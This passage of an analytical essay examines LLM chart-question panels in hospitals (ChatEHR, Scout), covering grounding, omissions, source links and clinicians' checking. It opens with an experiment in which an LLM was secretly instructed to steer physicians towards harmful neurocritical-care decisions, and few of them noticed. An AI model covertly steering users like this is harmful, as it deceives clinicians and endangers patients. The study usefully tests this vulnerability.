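*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a conversation can lead physicians astray. In this randomised experiment, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of decisions about cases in their own field, neurocritical care. Each physician used the same LLM under two conditions. The researchers had secretly instructed it to steer the physician towards harmful choices in one condition and correct choices in the other.

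The physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of the targeted points with the adversarial version and 2% with the other. Their rate of correct decisions was 25% with the adversarial version and 83% with the other. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two in the whole study suspected systematic steering.

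This was a deliberate attempt to mislead, whereas an ordinary panel that repeats an outdated medication list will not keep producing arguments for it. The experiment also used dialogue in both conditions, so it shows that physicians can be very vulnerable to wrong advice in a conversation, but not that the conversation made them more vulnerable than a page of text would have. The trial by Qazi and colleagues has the same limitation. About 70% of its physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, but no group saw the same suggestions as static text.

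It is difficult to compare chat fairly with static text because a conversation changes the content as well as the format. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial in which members of the public used LLMs to work out what was wrong with a patient. The LLMs were 83% accurate when users' questions stood alone and 64% accurate in back-and-forth conversations. If a chat group makes more mistakes than a group with static text, some of the difference may come from worse answers.

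To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same wrong statement about apixaban, with the same supporting note. One group would read it below the summary, and the other would receive it in reply to a question they had typed. If fewer doctors in the second group opened the record, the conversation would be increasing reliance. But more of them might open it, since typing a question might make doctors think harder about what they need to know.

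### Getting the panel to disagree

The argument that errors accumulate is weaker if the doctor and the LLM tend to fail on different charts. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* describes a *BMJ Quality and Safety* editorial on this point. Emotion and context can bias a clinician, while a model's bias reflects statistical associations, so similar mistakes may have different causes. A doctor at the end of a night shift might overlook a bleed that an LLM would easily find, but she needs to phrase her question in a way that lets the panel report it.

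Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the LLM's own view before telling it what the clinician thinks, at least with models that conform easily. A doctor using a question panel would therefore ask "What blood thinners has she taken, and when did each one start and stop?" before mentioning apixaban. The answer would take longer to read than a yes or no, but if it gave a stop date in May, the doctor could see that it contradicted the summary even if she hadn't suspected an error.

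If a clinician has already given the model her opinion, admitting doubt helps. Adding a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost because of misleading reasoning, and it kept the benefit of good reasoning. Telling the model in its standing instructions that the user was an inexperienced clinician had a similar effect in some models. A hospital could add that instruction once for everyone, without relying on doctors to phrase their questions carefully.

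Software can also examine the question before answering it. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) describes a method that checks a question's premise against retrieved facts and warns the LLM if they conflict. For questions about bleeding, the panel would also need to distinguish a record that rules out bleeding from one that never mentions it. *VeriFact* (2025), a tool that checks AI-written clinical text against the record, has separate labels for statements the record does not support and statements it does not address. "No note I searched mentions bleeding" is a more honest answer than "She has no history of bleeding", and more likely to make a doctor ask the patient.

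Asking the same model many times removes some errors. When Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. This method filters out mistakes that vary between runs but keeps those the model makes nearly every time.

A different model has a better chance of catching those. In the Finnish study, no model was best on every question. Accuracy on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models, so switching models could turn a nearly certain error into a nearly certain correct answer. But the average for that question was only 62.8%, so a second model chosen at random might well fail too. Two models that agree may still share a mistake or rely on the same outdated note, but if they disagree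 about apixaban, the doctor at least knows what to look up.

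## What restricting answers to the record does and does not prevent

A grounding restriction limits the AI to answering from the patient's record or other named sources. It is mainly meant to stop the panel from filling gaps in the chart with what is typical of similar patients. It may also protect clinical judgement, since a panel that only reports the record leaves the decision to the doctor.

Answers from current panels rarely contain made-up facts. Whether they protect the doctor's judgement depends on how complete and up to date they are, and on whether the doctor asked for a fact or an opinion.

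### How ChatEHR limits its answers

In ChatEHR, the restriction begins when the clinician picks data sources and a time range, before she types a question. Shah and colleagues report that about a third of sessions use every type of data available, including records from other hospitals. In the rest, the model has no access to some of the chart, whatever its instructions. If the cardiologist's letter about apixaban came from another hospital and the clinician left out external records, the model cannot find it, whatever she asks.

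The software then loads the selected data into the model, along with a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every question. ChatEHR's system prompt tells the model to answer "based solely on the notes provided" and not to fill gaps with assumptions or general medical knowledge. If the notes do not contain the answer, the model should explain that the information is absent or may fall outside the chosen time range. It may then offer related findings.

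The prompt also includes an instruction to keep the original abbreviations when quoting a note. This should prevent wrong expansions like those physicians mostly left uncorrected in the paediatric emergency trial.

The prompt has no instruction for the model to refuse to diagnose or recommend. It describes the model's main function as "referencing and interpreting" the patient's data, and interpreting data goes further than reporting it.

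Stanford's way of choosing the prompt also favoured interpretation. The team tested three versions on ten patient records, asking five questions about diagnostic reasoning, the interpretation of findings and management planning. A physician gave each of the 150 answers a full point if it was accurate and complete, half a point if it was incomplete or of limited clinical use, and nothing if it was wrong or unhelpful. The winning version therefore gave the most useful answers to questions that mostly called for judgement. Nigam Shah's statement that ChatEHR is not meant for medical advice describes how clinicians should use it, and the prompt does little to enforce that.

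### How Scout limits its answers

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes how Scout searches the record in steps. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's potassium changed after she started a new blood pressure drug. An LLM called the orchestrator plans the search. It first finds when the doctor ordered the drug, then has a subagent (a helper program that also uses an LLM) select the laboratory results from that period. For simple questions about notes, a single subagent picks out the relevant passages.

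Each piece of evidence keeps a link to its source, and that link becomes a citation in the answer. The software also checks that it has some evidence before it writes the answer, and applies safety rules to the result.

The two designs can miss things in different ways. The model that writes Scout's answer can use only what the subagents select, so it misses any letter they overlook. Saukkoriipi and colleagues prefer to give the model the whole record, because it is often unclear in advance which parts will matter. But that works only if the record fits within the model's input limit. Llama-Poro-2-70B, one of the models in their Finnish study, was 92.6% accurate on the shortest quarter of records and 6.2% accurate on the longest quarter, which exceeded its limit.

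ChatEHR avoids that collapse by splitting long records into chunks, but the June medication list and the letter from May could then end up in different chunks. The software would have to detect the conflict when it combines the partial answers.

### Few invented facts

Duke's researchers checked 187 claims from five Scout outputs by hand and found related content in the chart for all of them, but six were unsupported in some way. Two of the six were true but lacked a proper citation. Problems with the other four included outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

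ChatEHR's summaries look worse, but Stanford's software-generated estimate of 0.73 hallucinations per summary may well be too high. When Duke ran a similar check on Scout using Stanford's prompts, 11 of the 17 claims it flagged in those five outputs turned out to be supported. However, that sample is small, and Duke used a different LLM as the judge.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the restriction. A grounded panel both gives the model the record and forbids it to use anything else. Giving the model the facts probably helps, as it did in the trials by Ping and colleagues. Neither Stanford nor Duke has reported what happens if the model gets the same record without the ban on outside knowledge. A recent model might invent very little even without the ban.

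### Missed passages

Omissions are a much bigger problem. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on BRIE, a set of 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital. An LLM wrote the questions and reference answers from the notes of 68 Stanford patients (a median of 400 notes each), and physicians checked both. The main measure was fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

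In a sample of 50 answers, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record, so the models rarely made things up. But they left out many of the facts in the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, including 78% of those facts when it received as many recent notes as would fit. The worst combination of model and method included 28%.

Cahoon's team tried five ways of giving the models the notes. Recall fell with all five when a question required facts from several encounters (visits or hospital stays). With two of the five, it also fell when the oldest relevant fact was more than 180,000 tokens (roughly 135,000 words) back.

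| What the model received | Change in recall when facts came from several encounters | Change in recall when the oldest fact was far back |
|---|---|---|
| As many recent notes as fit | −12 points | −16 points |
| The latest 180,000 tokens of notes | −10 points | −25 points |
| Passages that share words with the question | −14 points | No significant drop |
| Passages similar in meaning to the question | −13 points | No significant drop |
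| Results of the model's own repeated searches | −20 points | No significant drop |

Searching the record helps with old facts because the software can look beyond recent notes. It doesn't solve the problem of combining facts from different encounters, and in BRIE, repeated searching made that problem worse. Scout also searches repeatedly, but it may do better because the searches in BRIE relied on keywords. A keyword search for "apixaban" would miss a letter that uses only the brand name, Eliquis, while a search by meaning should find it.

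Some of the omissions could mislead a doctor even though every sentence in the answer was true. One question was about earlier pancreatitis in a patient with upper abdominal pain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included alcohol-related episodes in December 2020 and May 2022 but omitted admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who read only about the confirmed episodes might be too quick to diagnose another one.

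Giving the model more text does not necessarily help. When asked about a patient's last urinary tract infection, Opus 4.7 mixed up separate admissions. It also missed the laboratory report that named the bacterium and the antibiotics that would work against it, although the report was in the text it had received. The model found the report when the software selected passages by meaning instead. Cahoon and colleagues attribute the errors to duplicated text and unclear dates.

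The recall figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Many questions had more than one reasonable answer, and average recall rose by 12 points when the researchers scored each response against the most favourable one. They also counted every fact equally, so some of the missed facts may have been trivial. All the patients had at least 100 notes, which makes their records harder than average, and newer models may miss less. But a new set of 1,000 questions from 2026 admissions was no easier for the one model the team tested on it.

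An incomplete answer can still be better than what a doctor would find alone. In Duke's randomised trial, 20 clinicians filled in structured reports with Scout or with the record alone, and reviewers who did not know which reports had used Scout scored them from 0 to 10. The reports written with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness. This is good evidence that a grounded panel can reduce omissions overall. But the clinicians' templates listed what to look for, such as the date of the last heart scan, and a doctor who asks a single question about blood thinners has no such list to prompt a search for missing facts.

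### Misread doses and failed searches

A grounded model can also find the right passage and misunderstand it. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke testing a Scout task for drafting discharge summaries noticed that the model occasionally misread doses written out in sentences and added them up incorrectly. In an invented example, a note says that a patient takes 40 mg in the morning and 20 mg in the evening, 60 mg in all. A model that added all three numbers would report 120 mg a day, even though it used only figures from the record.

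The wrong totals looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues report that only reviewers who knew clinical documentation conventions could spot them. Duke caught the problem before any affected text entered a patient's chart. It told the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses, first in that task and eventually in Scout's system prompt, which covers every user. This goes further than an ordinary grounding restriction by also limiting what the model may do with the facts it finds. The rule makes sense for doses, but applying it to everything would remove much of what makes the panel useful.

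The next month, Duke found a flaw in the restriction. In rare cases, a subagent could start returning evidence and then fail, leaving Scout with nothing to support its final answer. The software checked for evidence only once, after the subagent's turn, so Scout could in principle still have written an unsupported answer. Duke moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer and added two tests that run before each new version goes live.

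The team found this flaw during testing, after clinicians had been using Scout for eight months. Duke does not have a complete list of incidents, so it is hard to know whether any clinicians received such an answer. The flaw shows that a grounding restriction can fail like any other software, and a doctor would have no reason to suspect that it had.

Even when the check works, it establishes only that Scout has some evidence, which may be insufficient or out of date. The June clinic note would pass the check, and Scout could then report that the woman with the head injury takes apixaban.

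### Errors already in the notes

If the notes are wrong, a panel that reports them faithfully will be wrong too. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* study in which Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs recognise false medical advice. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also used social media posts and invented cases, and ran more than 3.4 million prompts through 20 models.

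With neutral wording, the models accepted the false advice in nearly half of the prompts based on discharge notes, even though the prompts included an instruction to look for incorrect information. They accepted much less of the misinformation from social media. One discharge note recommended cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default.

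Larger models accepted fewer of the false claims. Across all the material, models with more than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) typically accepted less than 25%, compared with more than 45% for models with fewer than 10 billion. This matters most for hospitals that run a small model on their own computers for privacy.

A grounding restriction might make this kind of error more likely. A model needs some medical knowledge to recognise that cold milk is bad advice, and ChatEHR's prompt tells it not to use medical knowledge from outside the notes. A strict panel would therefore pass the advice on. If it also named the source note, most doctors would see the problem at once, so the restriction may do little harm when the error is a false medical claim.

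False facts about the patient are more dangerous, because medical knowledge doesn't help detect them. The panel could detect that the June list is out of date only by comparing it with the letter from May. Restricting answers to the record allows that comparison but does not require it. A hospital could also instruct the panel to report any conflict between notes, with dates, but this would help only if the software had retrieved both documents.

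### Where reporting becomes judging

The right document could answer "Is she on a blood thinner?", but nobody can look up the answer to "Is she a candidate for anticoagulation?", which is about whether she should take one. The chart contains relevant facts, such as her atrial fibrillation, her age, the stomach bleed and now a fall, but somebody has to weigh her risk of a stroke against her risk of bleeding, using medical knowledge and, ideally, her own wishes.

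A panel that strictly followed ChatEHR's prompt would list those facts, or report that her cardiologist stopped apixaban in May and why. If it answered "Yes, she has atrial fibrillation and takes apixaban", it would be presenting an old prescription as a recommendation. A doctor who checked the June note would find both facts there, but the note would not support the "yes".

Clinicians ask panels for judgements even when answers are restricted to the record. About one in seven Scout tasks is a request for an evaluation of some kind. One Duke user asked Scout to determine a patient's ESI level, a score for how urgently an emergency department patient needs care. Another asked for an overnight assessment and plan for a patient in intensive care. Scout is not supposed to diagnose or recommend treatment. Yeh and colleagues published these prompts without Scout's answers, so it is unclear whether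 Scout refused.

The true share of requests for evaluation is probably higher than one in seven, because Duke's classification gave drafting priority over evaluation. A request for a note that contained a treatment plan, for example, would have counted as drafting.

A request can easily move from facts to judgement, as one task in Duke's trial shows. Two physicians had to determine whether patients had treatment-resistant depression. They first listed each patient's medicines and depression scores, which are facts in the chart. They then had to decide whether each drug trial had been long enough and at an adequate dose, and explain why the patient might meet the criteria. If Scout does all of this, each line can have a source in the record, but the conclusion still depends on the standard Scout applies for an adequate drug trial.

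Stanford has put some judgements into separate tools called "automations", which run a fixed prompt on many charts. The Stanford article that quotes Shah on medical advice describes automations that decide whether a patient could move to another hospital unit. Others flag patients who may be suitable for hospice care. According to Shah Lab, 60% of ChatEHR's use now goes through the programming interface that runs these automations.

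Automations are closer to the alerts in older research than to a question panel, but they are easier to test than the chat box. Each automation uses a fixed question, so Stanford can test it on charts that clinicians have already labelled. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions that they gave feedback on. Nobody can test the chat box this way for every judgement a doctor might ask for, and Stanford's evaluations found that most LLMs struggled with clinical decision support.

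A panel cannot avoid interpretation altogether. In the Finnish study, a simple program that searched for matching text answered only 45.4% of the questions correctly, less than half as many as the best LLM. Even finding out when a treatment started can mean working out which of several notes is right. But a panel could still be built to work out what happened to a patient without deciding what should happen next.

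### Does a narrow scope protect judgement?

The best argument for a narrow scope is that doctors can check the panel's answers. A doctor can confirm that a cardiologist stopped apixaban in May by opening the cardiologist's letter, but no single document can confirm that the patient should restart it. A narrow panel also doesn't give her a verdict before she has thought about the case, and the experiments with mammograms and prescribing alerts suggest that wrong verdicts are hard to resist.

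The argument against restricting answers to the record is that the label "from the chart" makes an answer seem more reliable than it is. A doctor who knows the panel uses only the record may treat its answer as though it were the record. But the errors that remain are mostly omissions, outdated facts and misreadings, which look like accurate reports. The same doctor might be more careful with a general chatbot because she knows it can make things up.

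As an example with invented numbers, suppose an unrestricted panel gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and a doctor checks half of the answers and catches every error she checks. Five errors get through. A restricted panel gives only six wrong answers in 100, but if she trusts it more and checks only one answer in six, five errors still get through. If she checks even fewer, more errors get through than with the unrestricted panel.

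If the panel refuses to give a clinical judgment, clinicians may also seek one elsewhere. A doctor who wants an opinion on anticoagulation could put the same facts to a general chatbot, and the hospital would have no log of the answer. Similarly, when Duke restricted who could write reusable prompts, staff developed them in personal documents outside its oversight.

The case for restricting answers to the record seems stronger, provided the panel makes clear which part of the record it searched. Wrong verdicts have misled clinicians in many experiments, while the idea that a "from the chart" label makes them careless is still only plausible.

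Nobody appears to have measured clinicians' judgement with and without a grounding restriction. BRIE and the *Lancet Digital Health* study tested models without clinicians. Gao and colleagues tested clinicians, but they compared Scout with the record alone, so their trial cannot separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of having an LLM. Yeh and colleagues say that Scout's effects on safety are not established.

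Participants in the trial rated their own performance about five points worse on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, although the reviewers found their work no less accurate. This is a hint that the label "from the chart" did not make them overconfident, but the lower ratings may also reflect that they were new to Scout and knew they had read less of the chart themselves. They could also have felt less sure of a whole report without doubting the one line in it that was wrong.

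## Whether linked sources lead clinicians to check

Source links connect an AI statement to the passage or result it is based on. Scout and Epic's Art provide them. After studying how residents edited its AI summaries, NYU Langone linked every fact in them to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The hope is that doctors will catch mistakes if they can reach the evidence in one click.

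Links make checking quicker, but it is less clear that clinicians use them. There is also some evidence that a link can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Whole notes, passages and sentences

The simplest links open a whole document. If a panel lists apixaban as a patient's medication and links to a six-page clinic note, the doctor still has to find the line that mentions it. Narrower links open a passage or even a single sentence. In Scout, selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" with the relevant passage from the note, so the user can compare the claim with its source without leaving the tool.

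A developer can also make the model quote the exact words it relies on, so that software can confirm the quoted text exists. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well LLMs do this for clinical claims. All of Claude Opus 5's quotes passed the check, as did 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's, but only 69.0% of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's did. Three small models failed to attach a verbatim quote to more than 40% of their claims. The test used medical guidelines, not charts, but a hospital that chooses a small model to save money would probably see gaps in its links.

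A genuine quote can still mislead. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do. In the invented case of the woman with the head injury, the June clinic note exists and lists apixaban, but it is too old to guide her treatment, so a more precise link to it would only help the doctor confirm the wrong answer faster.

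### Click to inspect

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a design in which every sentence of a summary is a link. Clicking a sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

To find the match, the software turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the summary sentence with every sentence in the note by cosine similarity:

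similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two vectors, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The software links to the sentence with the highest score. It classifies the match as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" if it is lower, but clinicians can click on the sentence either way. The team chose 0.70 by having clinicians review the matches and did not formally validate it.

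The word "verified" overstates what this check shows, because similarity is better at detecting that two sentences are about the same thing than that one proves the other. "Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and "Discontinue apixaban 5 mg twice daily" differ by one word, so they could well score above 0.70. The software also searches only the note that the summary sentence came from. If that was the June note, clicking the link won't lead the clinician to the cardiologist's letter from May.

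In the usability study, 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians tried the design on two invented charts during half-hour video calls. They rated it highly, with a mean of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. They liked being able to check important or surprising statements without losing their place. One said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary".

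Trust is useful only when the summary is right, and the study did not test what happens when it is wrong. Parambath and colleagues did not seed errors, count how many errors participants caught, time the checks, or compare the design with ordinary citations. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the design helps clinicians find mistakes. All three hold equity in Abstractive Health, the company that makes the tool. The study is decent evidence that clinicians would be willing to use such links, which matters because they are unlikely to check sources with a clumsy tool.

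*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot in which physicians who relied on linked summaries of heart failure patients' records often reviewed charts more efficiently, without a loss of accuracy.

### What Scout's trial measured

The most rigorous test of a panel with source links is Duke's randomised crossover trial of Scout. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 participants from seven specialties: seven attending physicians, three trainees, three advanced practice providers, and seven nurses or other clinical staff. Each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone, for a total of 200. The order of the two sets was randomised. The tasks included preparing a patient's history for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists discuss cancer treatment) and listing what had changed since a kidney patient's last visit.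 Participants did not already know the patients.

| | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case (geometric mean) | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Accuracy (0 to 10) | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness (0 to 10) | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance (0 to 10) | 8.50 | 8.55 |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 32.81 | 24.07 |

For quality, the trial tested whether Scout was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. This required the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores to stay above −0.5. For accuracy, the interval was −0.20 to 0.61, well above that limit.

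An average score can stay high even if a few reports are bad. On the trial's scale, an 8 means no clinically significant errors, while a 3 means that more claims are wrong or unsupported than accurate. If four of the 100 Scout reports had fallen from 8 to 3 and the rest had not changed, the average would have dropped by only 0.2 points. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published averages do not rule it out.

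The senior physician who scored each set of reports had also written the task and chosen the patients. That physician knew the charts, which should have made errors easier to spot, and did not know which reports came from Scout. But each task had only one evaluator, so if that physician had overlooked a fact in the chart, a report that left it out would probably not have lost points.

The instructions matter more for the question of source links, because participants were told to verify their work in the Scout cases, using either Scout or the record. They were also told to stop the clock only when they would be comfortable having the case reviewed for further action. The 6.03 minutes therefore include some checking. The quality scores describe Scout as used by people who had been told to check its work and knew that an expert would grade the result.

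Gao and colleagues do not report how many evidence cards participants opened, and the evaluators did not score Scout's drafts before participants had worked on them, so it is hard to know what the checking contributed. Users who skip the check lose little if the drafts were already as good as the final reports, but if participants removed errors, those users will be faster and less accurate than the trial suggests. Duke's rules make users responsible for validating the output of their own saved prompts, according to Yeh and colleagues, but busy doctors, unlike the trial participants, have no evaluator scoring their work.

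### How often people open sources

No hospital appears to have published how often clinicians open source links in a chart summary or question panel. In a survey reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI outputs, largely by consulting trusted databases or clicking on citations. The figure is self-reported, and Wolters Kluwer sells one such database, UpToDate.

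Studies that tracked clicks found much less checking, but their participants were not clinicians. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged with references most when using ChatGPT, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. They still rated their satisfaction with most chatbots above 4 out of 5.

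Doctors with patients may not behave like twelve students with questions about autumn leaves. But given the gap between hovering and clicking, an easy change to question panels might help. More doctors might read the source passage if it appeared when they moved the cursor over a statement.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 308 American adults, who each received answers with source links in four tasks. Of these, 189 never opened a link, while 45 checked habitually, opening at least one in every task. When the answers had no explanation, participants opened sources about as often for wrong answers (27.9%) as for right ones (28.2%), so they were not directing their checks towards the errors.

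### Sources, explanations and wrong answers

The same experiment tested whether sources protect people from wrong answers. Participants answered eight yes-or-no-style factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
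|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers were so persuasive because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. This is a problem for question panels, since LLMs tend to give explanations even when users don't ask for them.

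Sources and explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources or an explanation, 65.3% wanted to ask one. This fell to 47.1% with sources and 25.6% with both sources and an explanation. If clinicians react the same way, adding sources and explanations to answers could be one reason most conversations in hospital panels end after a single question.

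When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly more often, but they still got most answers wrong. They were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for participants who had sources but left them closed. More careful participants may have been more likely to open the sources, so the links themselves may explain only part of the difference.

The conditions were also favourable because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict Theta when it was wrong. But in a chart, a wrong answer often comes from a note that contains the same mistake.

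In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what physicians do when a source seems to support a wrong answer. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches dermatology texts. They had to rate whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer before they could change their own.

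On average, CORA helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. What they did when CORA disagreed with them depended heavily on the citations:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

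The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously. Chanda and colleagues call the result observational, but a gap of 57 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

Every physician in this study had to assess the sources, so failure to open them cannot explain the errors. Chanda and colleagues think some passages discussed the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice this. They cite earlier experiments with similar results. In radiology, heatmaps showing which part of an image led to an AI's diagnosis made radiologists defer to the diagnosis faster, whether or not it was correct. In another study, citations made people trust an LLM's answers more even when the researchers had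 picked them at random.

In the apixaban case, the June note does support the panel's answer. If the dermatology result also applies here, a doctor would be least likely to resist the panel's answer in a case like this.

### The cost of checking

A check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the statement is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *H* is the harm the error would do, and *c* is the effort the check takes. *H* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of a clinician's time.

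Checking every statement soon takes too long. The five Scout outputs that Duke's researchers examined by hand contained about 37 claims each. If an output has 40 statements and each check takes 20 seconds, a full review would take a little over 13 minutes. In the trial, Scout saved 3.6 minutes per case, enough for about 11 checks beyond those the participants had already done. To review all 40 statements in the time saved, a clinician would need to spend less than 5.5 seconds on each. A link to a highlighted sentence might make that possible for simple facts, but a link to a whole note would not.

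In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians checked everything in 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases, with charts of the patient's data beside the text. They changed an average of only 8.3% of the content, and there were no safety-critical errors. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no improvement over writing the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", because physicians who are responsible for a report feel obliged to check all of it, however good the draft is. The evidence is limited, since the study had only three physicians and did not time them, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

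Checking therefore has to be selective if the panel is to save time. Suppose that 2% of statements are wrong, which is close to what Duke found by hand, and that a 20-second check reveals 80% of errors. The check pays when:

*H* > 20 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 1,250 seconds

So the check is worth making if the error would do at least as much harm as losing 21 minutes of a clinician's time. The apixaban statement easily meets that threshold, since giving a reversal drug to someone who doesn't need it can cause a dangerous clot. An error in the date of an old flu vaccination would usually do less harm than that.

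The formula also shows the limits of a convenient link. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that opening the linked note takes 20 seconds but reveals an outdated prescription only 10% of the time. Searching the chart for every mention of apixaban takes 90 seconds and reveals it 80% of the time. The search takes four and a half times as long but catches eight times as many errors. A doctor who feels reassured after opening the link and skips the search would miss most of the errors the search would have caught.

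### What should guide the choice

A doctor can usually judge the harm an error would do better than the chance that a statement is wrong, because she knows what she is about to decide and which facts the decision depends on. Before reversing a blood thinner, for example, she should check whether the patient takes one. Most decisions rest on a few such facts, so checking them should fit within the time saved. Clinicians in the click-to-inspect study described doing something similar, verifying "the statements that matter".

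They also wanted to check unexpected statements. This is sensible, but it will mostly catch errors that look odd. Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources no more often for wrong answers than for right ones. A clinician who has never met the patient may be little better at picking out a plausible mistake in a chart to check.

Software could help by showing where the AI is unsure, though the design of the display evidently matters. With one uncertainty display tested in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people clicked on links for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of right ones. The rates for wrong and right answers did not differ significantly without a display, or when the display showed uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words).

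If a doctor has time to check 11 of 40 statements and one of the 40 is wrong, picking at random gives her about a 27% chance of checking it. If she were 1.7 times as likely to check a wrong statement as a right one, the chance would rise to about 47%. This assumes that an effect on whole answers would also hold for individual lines in a summary, which may be optimistic.

An uncertainty display might not help with the apixaban, because the June note is clear and gives no cause for uncertainty. Showing that the source is a copied list, or that another document contradicts it, would be more useful. People seem to notice contradictions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems warn users when a search has found only weak evidence, and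 indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

Such warnings could create a new form of automation bias. If the panel marks three doubtful lines, a busy doctor may check those and assume the other 37 are fine. The students in the electronic prescribing experiment did much the same when the software failed to raise an alert. The panel would be safer if doctors still checked the facts behind their decision, marked or not.

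### Omissions have no link

Source links are attached to statements, so a fact missing from the summary has no link. The doctor treating the woman with the head injury could find a supporting passage for every statement in the summary and still not learn about the stomach bleed. This checking might also make the doctor more confident that the summary was complete, although it would have tested only whether the summary was accurate.

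She might still come across the bleed by accident while checking something else. If she opens the whole June note to look for apixaban, she may see a line about a hospital stay in May, which she would not see if a link took her straight to the medication list. The most convenient link for confirming a statement may therefore be the least likely to reveal what the summary left out. Nobody seems to have tested this trade-off, but researchers could do so by deliberately leaving facts out of summaries and comparing how often clinicians notice with each kind of link.

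Software could also list the documents that the summary doesn't use. The list would include the cardiologist's letter, but also most of the chart, since a summary may use only a small share of the notes. Limiting the list to specialists' letters and discharge summaries from the past year would make it short enough to read. A doctor who saw an unused cardiology letter from May would then have a reason to open it, even if she hadn't thought to ask about bleeding.

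## Disclaimers, training and required pauses

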